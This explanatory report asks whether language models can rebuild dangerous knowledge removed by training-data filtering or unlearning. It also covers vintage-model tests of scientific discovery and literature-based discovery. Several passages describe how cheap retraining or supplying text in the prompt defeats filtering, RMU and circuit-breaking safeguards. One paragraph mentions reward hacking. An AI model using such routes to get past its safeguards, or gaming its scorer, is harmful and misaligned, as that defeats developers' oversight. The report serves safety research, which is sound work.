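Filtered and unfiltered models both knew more medicine as they got larger, but the unfiltered ones improved faster because they could learn from the medical text. The result is good evidence that a model with up to 1.8 billion weights doesn't recover most of medicine by learning biology and general knowledge. It is much weaker evidence about a model that can reason for thousands of words, because the experiment varied the amount of training computation but not how long a model could reason about a question.

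A study from October 2026 found a similar pattern in protein language models. Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, and biologists write them as strings of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in missing letters, and in doing so picks up patterns that help predict a protein's properties. Developers usually release these models openly, and some, including the makers of ESM3-open, have left viral proteins out of the training data as a precaution.

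Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights on filtered and unfiltered data. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and similar non-viral ones. Filtering made models with at least 35 million weights worse at filling in missing letters in viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. It had more effect on larger models.

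The researchers also tested how well the models rank the effects of mutations, using a correlation that would be 1 for a perfect ranking. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest when the training data was unfiltered, and by 0.071 when proteins labelled as viral were removed. The filtered models therefore got about 36% of the improvement, though the uncertainty is large, with a plausible range from 13% to 60%. For non-viral proteins, they got 99% of the improvement seen without a filter.

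Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring how much of a missing subject a model can recover from related subjects. Some of what the model learned about other proteins evidently helped with viral ones, but it did not replace most of the benefit of seeing viral proteins. The average also hides large differences, since a single family of viruses accounted for most of the harm from filtering. The filter behind the 36% figure left non-viral relatives of the viral proteins in the corpus, so the model still had some close hints. Recognising patterns in proteins is also quite different from reasoning about a technical problem in words.

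### Hidden knowledge and new lessons

Unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the unwanted subject. One method, RMU, trains the model until its internal activity on unwanted text looks random, while keeping its activity on other text unchanged. Another, circuit breaking, pushes the activity on unwanted text away from its original direction. The model then answers questions about the subject badly, but the information may still be in its weights.

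Retraining can show whether the knowledge was still there. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the test. The models treated with circuit breaking quickly regained their biology knowledge. They can't have learned it from the articles, so they must have had it all along. The filtered models' scores did not change, which suggests that they lacked the knowledge.

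Filtering also withstood hostile retraining better than earlier safeguards, which had typically failed within a few hundred steps. After 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, the filtered models had improved but still performed well below the unfiltered model. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

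Yet 300 million tokens is tiny compared with the 550 billion in the original training. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would cost less than $100 in computing time. They assume that 300 million tokens is enough for a full recovery, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't find that, so the figure is better read as the cost of the retraining O'Brien and colleagues tried. The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues thought collecting it might be the main obstacle, and noted that the WMDP datasets and tests had cost over $200,000 to make.

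Maiwald and colleagues could restore their own largest model's performance on viral proteins for about $80 by retraining it on the proteins they had removed. The cost rose with model size but stayed small. In these cases, someone who already has the missing material teaches it to the model. That is a serious problem for developers who publish their models' weights, since they can't stop users from retraining them, but it isn't evidence about whether the model could have inferred the material.

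### Putting the missing facts in the prompt

Putting the information in the prompt is even easier. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on 1,000 questions drawn from the abstracts of biology papers, with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, so they could still read and use technical biology even though they lacked the facts.

A model can also work out information again after unlearning. In *UnUnlearning* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues argue that unlearning is not enough to control what a model produces, and O'Brien and colleagues cite them for the point that a model doesn't have to know harmful information to provide it. Suppose a developer uses unlearning to remove the density of halvite from a model, and a user then gives the model the weight and volume of the museum's bell. The model can immediately calculate the density again, because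 it can still divide the weight by the volume.

Circuit breaking helped here by making the models worse at using biology information in the prompt. But every defence failed when the researchers both retrained the models and put the relevant text in the prompt.

In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a model with a search tool might add little, since people could search for the same information themselves. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a collection of his posts on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) says he had been thinking too much about the chatbots of 2025 and no longer finds this argument reassuring. He knows how to code, but he still gets a lot of help from AI systems that run his experiments. He now worries that his paper painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering, which he considers insufficient by itself for models with public weights.

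### The reconstruction objection

A forum reader who had seen O'Brien's summary of the paper raised the concern that a clever model might put together dangerous knowledge from what a filter leaves behind, even if nobody retrained the model or gave it the missing text. A filter removes explicit descriptions of a dangerous technology, but it leaves general physics and chemistry, as well as traces of the technology in news stories, fiction and accounts of loosely related experiments.

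The user wouldn't have to name the technology. In our example, someone could ask a model whose training text never mentioned halvite for a metal that melts below 700 °C, rings clearly and weighs about 6 kilograms per litre. If the model has learned enough about metals in general, it might produce something close to the foundry's recipe. The reader asked whether the researchers had tried indirect questions like this.

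According to this objection, a developer can prevent reconstruction only by severely weakening the model's general abilities, either by removing all physics and chemistry from the training text or by making the model worse at reasoning. The abilities that let a model reconstruct something harmful also make it useful for everything else. The reader conceded that language models had so far been poor at such inventive work and might always be, but thought that the traces in ordinary text could make reconstruction easier than true invention.

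Another reader went further and said that a model so easily kept ignorant can't be very intelligent, since someone who knows a lot of chemistry would almost certainly think of explosives. That is plausible for such a general idea, but a technical design also includes quantities, materials and procedures, few of which follow from the general idea.

The objection has some historical support. The Smyth report was in effect filtered, and the physicists in Philadelphia still recovered one of the omitted ideas, though only in outline.

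Researchers use the term *deep unlearning* for removing a fact so thoroughly that it can't be deduced from the facts that remain. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget halvite's density. Deleting the number isn't enough if the model still knows that a halvite bell weighs 54 kilograms and contains 9 litres of metal. The developer must also delete the weight or the volume. If the model knows the weight and volume of 300 bells, hiding the density takes at least 300 more deletions, one for each bell. Deleting a general law would do wider damage, because thousands of other facts may depend on it.

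This is a good argument that filtering can't hide everything, but "only crippling the model would help" is too strong. The argument applies to scattered facts and derivable results, which the remaining text implies, but not to unmeasured facts or to a measurement that appeared only in the deleted documents and that no theory can predict, such as the result of a test on a halvite hinge. A design that depends on several such measurements would be hard to reconstruct however well the model reasons, unless someone can repeat the tests.

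Filtering can also make reconstruction less reliable without making it impossible. If a model has to derive every value that a deleted manual gave, the small chances of error add up, and the user no longer has the manual to check the answers against. This protection should weaken as models get better at reasoning and make fewer mistakes.

O'Brien and colleagues partly answer the objection in explaining why filtering worked for biology when other researchers had found it less helpful against toxic language. They hypothesize that a model can become rude from many sources, whereas scientific and engineering knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents. If so, removing that subset should work. The argument is convincing for knowledge of a particular measurement, but less so for conclusions that follow from widely taught principles, since their sources are spread across the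 whole of science.

Rathi and Radford give an example of how little direct text a model sometimes needs. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned from English documents that occasionally contained a few words of French, and researchers could still get basic French out of it. It had therefore learned from fragments of French, rather than inferring the language without seeing any. A filter that deletes only documents about a subject would leave such fragments behind. Token filtering handles them better, but it can't recognise a hint that contains no suspicious words. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some text improves a model's abilities in a subject without containing any knowledge of it.

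O'Brien writes in a 2026 post that aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't hold up as models become more capable. He thinks a robust safeguard would also have to stop a model from reasoning about the dangerous subject when given the information, and that this will take new science rather than more of the known techniques. He doesn't treat reconstructing the knowledge from first principles as a separate problem.

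### The missing test

None of these experiments tested the objection directly. O'Brien and colleagues skipped the usual separate stage of training models to follow instructions, although some of their training text consisted of instructions and answers. They stopped improving their models once the unfiltered version could answer about half of the original WMDP questions, and the models picked answers without writing out any reasoning. Such models would probably have failed to derive a technical result from first principles even in a subject that nobody had filtered, so asking them to do it would have been pointless. Rathi and Radford's largest model was smaller than these. Its free-response answers were about common health questions, so they do not show what it could have worked out with time and a good knowledge of chemistry.

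A proper test would compare two strong reasoning models trained on the same text, except that one model's text would be filtered to remove a harmless subject, such as a branch of medicine. Researchers would choose questions whose answers follow from the remaining science, let both models reason at length without a search tool, and sort the filtered model's correct answers by how many steps they required. They would also ask for measured values that can't be derived from the remaining text. If the filtered model got many of the derivable answers but only guessed at the measured values, that would support the objection that models can reconstruct removed knowledge, but only where it can be derived from what remains.

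Nobody appears to have published such a test. One reason is cost. O'Brien and colleagues had $476,000 worth of computing for their training runs, and their models were far below the leading ones of the time. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the paper, says companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources, but "who knows if they do it." She says they reveal little about how they prepare their training data because of competition and fears about copyright.

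OpenAI may already have trained one of the two models this comparison needs, a filtered model that can reason in writing. Fortune reports that the company said it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of the training data for the open-weight model it released in August 2025. But O'Brien and colleagues looked at such statements from several leading developers and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much of it, or how well the filter had worked. Without those details and an unfiltered twin, outsiders can't tell whether the model reconstructed a correct answer or learned it from a page that the filter missed.

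Researchers can avoid part of this problem by filtering the training text by date instead of by subject. A vintage model is trained only on text written up to a certain year, so they can test whether it can make discoveries that people made later. They still have to make sure that no later text was included by mistake.

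## Can a model trained only on old text reach later discoveries?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford take up his question in *Introducing talkie* (2026) and suggest similar ones about later inventions. Researchers test such questions by putting them to a model trained only on old text and comparing its answers with what people later found.

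Unlike a subject filter, a date filter doesn't need to detect hints. A 1911 cutoff removes Einstein's 1915 papers and everything later written about them, but keeps whatever a physicist could have read in 1911. It also removes any sign that a better theory of gravity exists, so a vintage model lacks an advantage the Livermore physicists had, since they knew there was something to find.

### The Einstein Test

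In May 2026, five researchers proposed a formal version, the Einstein Test, in *Communications of the ACM*. An expert committee picks a historical breakthrough, such as special relativity, and gathers what people knew before it. The AI system may learn only from that knowledge. The testers then describe the problem scientists faced at the time, and the system passes if it produces a theory that is formally equivalent to the historical one or better.

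The description could easily reveal too much. Suppose physicists in 1905 had 1,000 unexplained observations, each equally likely to lead to a new theory. Telling the system which one matters gives it log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits of evidence before it starts. The five researchers warn against this kind of "guiding hand", but any description must include some observations and omit others.

The system may also ask for experiments. A team of experts gives it the result if scientists of the period had it or could have obtained it. If those scientists couldn't have done the experiment, the system can propose another way of getting the data, which the experts must arrange. A system that passed with this help would have shown that it can do science, but not that it can infer a theory from text alone. To find that out, the testers would have to refuse its requests.

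The proposal leaves the time limits and the number of breakthroughs for experts to settle, and nobody appears to have run the full test.

### A model from 1930

The largest vintage model Levine and colleagues knew of in April 2026 was their own, talkie. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. They included text only up to the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to that date. That cutoff is too late for Hassabis's question, since people had been writing about general relativity for fifteen years by then.

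A 1930 training cutoff is early enough to test other discoveries. Levine and colleagues cite Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines, and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent on xerography, the process behind photocopiers. Turing's result is the fairest test of pure inference, because it follows from logic and anyone can check the proof. A model could describe a copying process that sounds like Carlson's, but perhaps nobody had measured by 1930 whether a particular coating holds its charge long enough. Levine and colleagues report no attempt at any of the three so far.

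Researchers tested whether vintage models, which are trained only on old text, could write programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s. They gave the models a few example programs in the prompt and 100 tries at each problem from a standard test. The vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, which contains a lot of code. Their only correct answers were one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to an example.

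The model's best answer was a program for decoding a simple cipher. The prompt contained a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model copied it and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but the model had 100 tries and could have succeeded by luck. A model with only a 1% chance of making the right change on each try would make it at least once in 100 independent tries about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100).

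The vintage models improved slowly but steadily at Python as they got larger. This is mild evidence that some ability to go beyond their training text grows with model size. It is weaker evidence about discovery, because the example programs showed the models what a solution looks like.

In another experiment, the researchers measured the probability that talkie assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The probability fell for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The method might eventually show how far ahead a model can forecast. But a description of a moon landing could get a low probability because of its vocabulary as well as the event itself.

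### Later facts in old text

The vintage model talkie has learned some facts from after 1930, although Levine and colleagues describe such models as free of contamination by construction. An earlier version with 7 billion weights had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The 13-billion version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The researchers had run a program over the corpus to catch anachronisms, but it missed some. Anachronisms can get in when a modern document carries the wrong date or an old book has a new introduction or footnotes.

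Even a very small amount of later text leaking into the corpus can matter. If one token in a million came from after 1930, a corpus of 260 billion tokens would contain 260,000 of them, enough for about two books. They would hardly help a model write Python unless they happened to contain code. But in a corpus meant to stop in 1911, a footnote from 1925 that explains how gravity bends light could ruin a test on general relativity.

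Efforts to improve the text can introduce more leaks. Everything in the corpus had to be transcribed from paper, and conventional scanning software makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, models trained on the software's output reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. AI scanners are more accurate but tend to insert modern facts, so Levine and colleagues are building a vintage scanner.

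Talkie's developers had a similar problem when they taught it to hold a conversation. They began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works, but then used Anthropic's Claude models to score talkie's replies and to chat with it. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version talked in lists, like a modern web article. The lists are harmless, but they show that a vintage model can pick up modern traits from a newer model used in its training, even if the original corpus is clean.

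### Physics from before 1900

Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis comes closer to the Einstein Test. Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion weights on 22 billion tokens written before 1900. He then gave it four physics problems that were solved later, supplying the observations that had puzzled physicists and asking the model to explain them.

He had a good reason to supply the observations, because some of the important measurements came after his 1900 cutoff. In 1902, for example, Philipp Lenard reported that brighter light knocks more electrons out of a metal but does not give them more energy. But supplying observations also makes the problem easier, because someone who knows the modern theory has picked out the facts it explains.

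Hla himself doubts the model's partial successes. He worries about reward hacking, where a model trained with reinforcement learning gets high scores without solving the problem. If the scorer rewards answers that resemble the modern theory, a model can learn to mention the right ideas without having a reason to believe them. Training on those scores would then put information from after 1900 into the weights. He also worries about parroting, since the model may have repeated familiar phrases that happen to sound right. A nineteenth-century author could write that light consists of particles, as Newton had thought, without having anything like quantum theory in mind.

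To separate a derivation from a lucky phrase, a researcher could ask for a number. Einstein's account of Lenard's result says that light of frequency f can give an electron a maximum energy of

E = h × f − W

where h is a constant of nature and W is the energy the electron needs to escape from the metal. A model that has understood the idea should be able to predict how much E rises when the frequency goes up by a given amount. A model that has only learned to write about packets of light could not.

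### Disguising the answer instead of removing it

Training a new model for every cutoff is a lot of work, so some researchers try to get a similar result from existing models. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without the field's technical vocabulary and ask language models to reconstruct the solutions. This lets them test far more capable models than talkie.

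But the models have still read about the discoveries. Removing the technical vocabulary may not hide much, since popular science writers also explain discoveries without it. For example, thousands of books explain relativity using a lamp on a moving train, so a model could recognize a puzzle about one even if the puzzle left out the word "relativity". The model could therefore answer correctly by partly remembering an explanation and filling in the gaps. Whoever writes the puzzle also knows the solution, which affects what they include.

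*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much replacing names and withholding statistics can change a model's score. The experimenters gave an OpenAI model with 20 billion weights two rival explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the existing theory, so guessing would score 50%. One pair was Einstein's relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's older theory of the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light. They described each case with its real names, with replaced names, and with replaced names and no statistics.

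| Case | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two constructed cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five cases | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The experimenters conclude that the model behaved as though it was recalling rather than judging. The overall fall from 87% to 48% supports them, but the model also did much better with the original names in the two cases they had made up, which it presumably hadn't read about. Meaningful names may therefore help a model reason as well as remember. The model also always got relativity right, perhaps because the description was recognisable even without the names. The experiment covered only five cases and one fairly small model, so its results are mainly a warning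 to anyone who relies on disguising the names.

Another shortcut is to let a modern model search only old documents. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) uses this method to test whether AI systems can identify questions that astronomers later found worth pursuing. The protocol tightly controls what a system can look up, but it can't remove what is already in the weights, and the paper acknowledges that this could undermine the result.

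### Can language models make the jump?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks today's language models would fail Hassabis's test even with perfect data. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) starts from a diagram Einstein drew in a letter to a friend. It shows a thinker jumping from experience to basic assumptions, or axioms, then deducing their consequences and checking those against experience. Zahavy argues that language models are good at finding patterns and are getting good at deduction, but can't make the jump from experience to axioms.

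Zahavy doubts that pattern-finding could have led to general relativity, because the data available to Einstein contained hardly any unexplained patterns. Physicists had confirmed to about one part in a billion that heavy and light objects fall alike, as Newton's theory requires. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. Zahavy thinks it might have kept the Vulcan explanation and never considered curved space.

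Deduction can't supply the axioms either, because it needs them to start. Einstein said he got his from imagining that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. Zahavy also discusses a thought experiment in which a physicist in a closed box accelerating through space sees dropped objects hit the floor just as they would on Earth. From such cases Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. This is abduction, the inference to an explanation that the fictional chatbots tested earlier. Zahavy believes it depended on Einstein's physical sense of falling, which a model trained on text has never had. He proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds where they can run experiments like these and observe the results.

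Zahavy concedes that a modern model given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity by deduction. It might even avoid one of Einstein's mistakes. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations contradicted Newton's theory for weak gravity. Einstein took two more years to correct this mistake. Zahavy thinks an AI system could find such an error by systematically dropping one assumption after another.

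This concession matters more for technical secrets than Zahavy's main claim does, because reconstructing a design seldom requires new laws of physics. Even if he is right that no language model could invent relativity, a model could still be very good at deriving results from existing knowledge.

There are also reasons to doubt the main claim, based on two facts that were in print by 1911. Zahavy acknowledges that a model could notice that Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance, conflicts with the newer physics of electromagnetism. This inconsistency gives a reasoner something to correct, even if all the measurements seem to fit Newton's theory. The Vulcan explanation was also in doubt by then, because astronomers had searched for the planet during several eclipses and not found it.

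Special relativity fits his account less well, because its key step had little to do with falling bodies. The formula for how time changes for a moving observer existed before Einstein's 1905 paper, but physicists such as Henri Poincaré treated the result as a fictitious time. Einstein's radical step was to say that it was simply time. A vintage model with a 1904 cutoff would have the formula in its training data, but to make the same discovery it would have to take the formula more literally than its inventors did.

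Zahavy also does not show that a reasoner needs a body. People have written a lot about falling, floating and riding in lifts, so a model can read that a falling person feels weightless. His evidence about how the idea arose is largely Einstein's own recollection, and even if that is accurate, there may be other ways to reach the idea. The paper is a case study of one discovery and includes no experiment in which a model with physical experience succeeds and a text-only one fails.

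*LLMs Can’t Jump and They Shouldn’t Have To*, a reply, agrees that language models can't jump but argues that they don't need to. It describes jumping as proposing an unobserved cause, such as germs, continental drift or curved spacetime. Continental drift suggests a better test than relativity for a model with a 1911 training cutoff. Alfred Wegener presented his theory in January 1912, and he relied on matching coastlines, rocks and fossils that other people had already described. His theory was close to what this report calls an unmade connection, and drawing it required no physical experience of a moving continent. However, a few earlier writers had suggested that continents move, so researchers would have to remove those texts or allow for them.

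*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) gives a less absolute account of what AI lacks. It lists the ability to choose the right question, to pursue a risky hypothesis long enough to test it, and to build a new theoretical framework, perhaps with new mathematics. These abilities depend on judgement and persistence, which developers might improve gradually, and it is hard to see why a system would need to experience gravity to acquire them.

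### Why a small model's failure says little

Talkie and Machina Mirabilis are tiny compared with current models. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* reports that Inkling, a 2026 model, has 975 billion weights, uses 41 billion of them at a time, and was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Its developer says it isn't the strongest model available. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights in use multiplied by the number of tokens. By that measure, Inkling took about 550 times as much computation to train as talkie and about 25,000 times as much as Machina Mirabilis.

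The gap matters especially for long derivations, because small chances of error compound. A small model that gets each of 20 steps right 80% of the time will succeed in about 1% of attempts, which looks like total inability, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in about 82%. The small model's failure would give little warning of the better model's success.

Comparing a model trained on old text with a matched modern model helps explain why the older one fails. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on modern web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 cut the difference by about half, and the two models were similar in basic language and arithmetic. If researchers gave both models Einstein's assumptions and neither could derive the consequences,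 the likely problem would be the models' size or training rather than the missing century of physics.

A success by a small model would be far more informative, provided that a leak, a hint or a lucky guess couldn't explain it. Researchers would also have to count the wrong answers. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* gives a mathematical reason. When a model goes beyond the facts it has seen, true discoveries and false claims come from the same pool of plausible guesses. If a fraction p of these guesses are true, the expected ratio of discoveries to false claims is p ÷ (1 − p). With p = 0.1, that is one discovery for every nine false claims. Researchers can use the historical record to identify the true one, but someone trying to reconstruct a secret has to test the guesses.

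### Not enough old text

The obvious remedy, a vintage model as capable as the leading ones of 2026, can't be trained because people before 1931 left too little text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT. That is still a small fraction of Inkling's 45 trillion tokens. They hoped to release a GPT-3-level model first, in the summer of 2026, but no larger successor to talkie seems to have appeared by early October.

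A corpus for Hassabis's question would be smaller still, because it would have to leave out the two decades before 1931. It would also need other languages, since Einstein and many of the physicists he relied on published in German and talkie's corpus is mostly English. Levine and colleagues want to add more languages, but say they need to know a language well to check documents in it.

Modern developers make up for a shortage of text partly by having other models write more, as the K2 Team did for nearly half of its corpus. For a vintage model, this text would bring in modern knowledge unless another vintage model wrote it. Text from a vintage model would add no new evidence about physics, though exercises it wrote might still help a model reason. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems from the period could also help. Nobody has shown how much these methods could improve a model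 that starts with so little text.

Smaller projects are now easy to start. In *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, Constantin (2026) describes building a model with 340 million weights and a cutoff of 1900 for about $80, and mentions another group's model with 7 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913. Such models are useful for finding leaks and trying out questions, but they are much too weak to show what a frontier model could infer.

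A later cutoff, such as 2010, would allow a far larger corpus, and researchers could test the model on discoveries from the following decade. But web pages change without notice and often lack a reliable date, so leaks would be harder to prevent. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity* uses existing open-weight models instead of training one from scratch, and asks for results from after their knowledge cutoffs. The researchers trained these models further to propose chemical formulas with given properties, or changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene activity, and counted only exact matches. These tasks are narrow, and a match is a much smaller step than a new theory of gravity, but it is closer to the kind of detail that a technical secret contains.

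King warns that indirect contamination remains possible with any date cutoff, and regards tests on unsolved problems as the strongest evidence. Examiners would record the question, the available information and any human help before anyone knows the result. No corpus can contain an answer that doesn't exist yet, and researchers can put such questions to the most capable models available. But the right answer isn't on record, as it is for past discoveries, so somebody has to prove the result or run the experiment.

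## How do models draw new results from published literature?

In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome entirely from published papers. He was not a physician and did no experiments. He called this kind of finding "undiscovered public knowledge." Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, explains it as published knowledge that goes unnoticed because the people who hold its parts work in separate fields and don't know of one another. Most later attempts to draw new results from old papers by computer are modeled on Swanson's work.

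### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The method links three ideas, usually labelled A, B and C. Some papers connect A with B, others connect B with C, and no paper connects A with C. In one example, A is Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off blood flow to the fingers, B is a property of the blood, and C is fish oil.

*EpiphaNet*, a paper about a discovery tool, describes how Swanson linked Raynaud's (A) to dietary fish oil (C) through properties of the blood (B). A few papers on Raynaud's reported that patients' blood was unusually viscous and that their red blood cells bent less easily than normal. Swanson then looked through papers on these blood factors whose titles did not mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. If patients suffer because their blood flows badly, fish oil might therefore help them. There were about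 2,000 articles on Raynaud's and 1,000 on dietary fish oil, but apparently nobody had connected the two before.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because thick blood could be a result of the syndrome instead of a cause, or fish oil could thin the blood too little to matter. Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College tested the idea in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They gave 32 patients capsules of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the examiners knew which. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time before an attack in the cold rose from 31 minutes to 46. Among patients with the primary form of the syndrome, which occurs without another disease, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients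 with the secondary form, which accompanies another disease, did not benefit.

Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, reasonably took the trial as support for his method, though the trial was small and the difference between 5 in 11 and 1 in 9 was barely statistically significant. The argument from blood viscosity also does not obviously explain why only one form of the syndrome should respond, so the trial provided information that the literature had not.

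### Too many connections

Swanson later wrote, with his collaborator Neil Smalheiser, that he had come across the connection by accident. A researcher can search for such connections deliberately in two ways. In *closed* discovery, the researcher starts with both A and C and looks for a B that would explain a link between them. In *open* discovery, the researcher starts with only A and has to find both B and C. This is much harder because almost everything in medicine is two steps away from almost everything else.

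*Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (Wren, 2004) shows how quickly indirect links between terms multiply. Wren's program processed 12.9 million medical records and linked any two terms, such as a gene and a disease, that appeared in the same title or abstract. It found about 10.9 million links among 112,805 terms, so the average term had about 193 direct links. Two steps from such a term could lead to as many as 193 × 193 ≈ 37,000 terms, a third of the total. Overlaps reduce this number, but common terms such as "blood", which appeared in 17.5% of the records, increase it.

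Wren therefore tried to rank the indirect links. For a direct link, he compared how often two terms appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

strength = P(A and B) ÷ (P(A) × P(B))

If halvite and bells each appear in 10% of records, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they actually appear together in 4%, the strength of their link is 4. For an indirect link between A and C, Wren took the weaker of the A-to-B and B-to-C strengths for each intermediate term B, then averaged these values over all such terms.

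When Wren ranked candidates by counting the terms linking each one to Raynaud's, fish oil came 1,025th. With his better measure it came 1,512th, even though the records by then included Swanson's paper and the trial. Wren thought the low rank reflected how little research had followed. He found only one other clinical study, in which fish oil had no significant effect on Raynaud's in patients with a particular blood disorder. Still, someone looking for a treatment on either list would have had to reject more than a thousand candidates before reaching fish oil.

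### Ranking materials by the company they keep

In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) combined thousands of weak links at once. A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word. The researchers' software gave each word 200 numbers, then went through 3.3 million scientific abstracts and used each word's numbers to predict the words around it, adjusting the numbers after each prediction. Two words that appear near similar words, such as the formulas of two battery materials, end up with similar numbers even if no abstract mentions both.

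The researchers measured similarity by the angle between two lists. With only two numbers per word, the formula is

similarity = (a₁ × b₁ + a₂ × b₂) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Suppose the vector for "halvite" is (3, 4), "resonant" is (4, 3) and "edible" is (4, −3). Each has length 5. The similarity of "halvite" and "resonant" is (12 + 12) ÷ 25 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, while the similarity of "halvite" and "edible" is (12 − 12) ÷ 25 = 0. If no abstract had ever mentioned halvite together with resonance, the 0.96 would be a prediction that one eventually will.

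Tshitoyan and colleagues did this with the word "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn a difference in temperature into electricity. They ranked 7,663 compounds that had never appeared in the same abstract as any thermoelectric term. One of the top candidates was a compound of caesium, silver, gallium and selenium. It tended to appear near words such as "chalcogenide", a chemical family that includes many good thermoelectrics, and "band gap", a property that most thermoelectrics have. These words connect the compound to "thermoelectric" in the same way that Swanson's B connects A to C.

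To see whether such predictions come true, the researchers retrained the software on 18 smaller collections, each ending in a different year between 2001 and 2018. On average, the top 50 candidates were eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to appear in the literature as thermoelectrics within five years. They were three times as likely as a random material with a band gap, a fairer comparison because it excludes many materials that no expert would have considered. Using only abstracts from before 2009, the software ranked a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium in its top five. Scientists first reported it as a thermoelectric in 2012, and it is now one of the best thermoelectrics known. Scientists suggested two others in that top five eight or nine years after the software could have predicted them, and nobody had yet studied the remaining two, which contain toxic or expensive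 elements.

This test counts a prediction as successful if scientists later studied the material, whether or not it worked well. Scientists read the same abstracts, so the software may partly have predicted what they would find interesting. A separate check suggests that its predictions also reflected the materials' properties. In physics calculations not used in training, the top ten candidates had an average power factor, which partly determines efficiency, 3.6 times that of all the candidates.

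The software used no chain of thought, and all its information about chemistry came from the words in the abstracts. If such a simple method can find candidates years early, the literature must contain a lot of evidence that its readers have not used. But the method produces only a ranked list of names, with no instructions for making the materials and no estimate of how efficient they will be.

### Retrieve, combine, rank, test

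Newer systems use a language model to run the whole search. King describes systems that divide the work among specialised parts for planning, searching the literature, writing code and criticising the results. The example of the imaginary halvite mould shows how these steps fit together.

A user asks for a mould that wet clay won't stick to. The system *retrieves* the potter's paper on chalky films by searching for surfaces that release clay, then the metallurgist's paper on halvite by searching for metals that form such films. It then *combines* them into the hypothesis that a halvite mould would release clay. Wren's program could only detect that "film" and "clay" appear together, but the model can read that the film prevents sticking, so it can discard many connections that make no sense.

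It still produces more hypotheses than anyone can test, so it has to rank them. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in 2025, does this with a tournament. Language models debate two hypotheses at a time and choose a winner, and each hypothesis gains or loses rating points, as a chess player does. Other parts of the system then improve the leading hypotheses and enter the new versions in the tournament. The judges are language models too, so a hypothesis may win merely because it sounds convincing.

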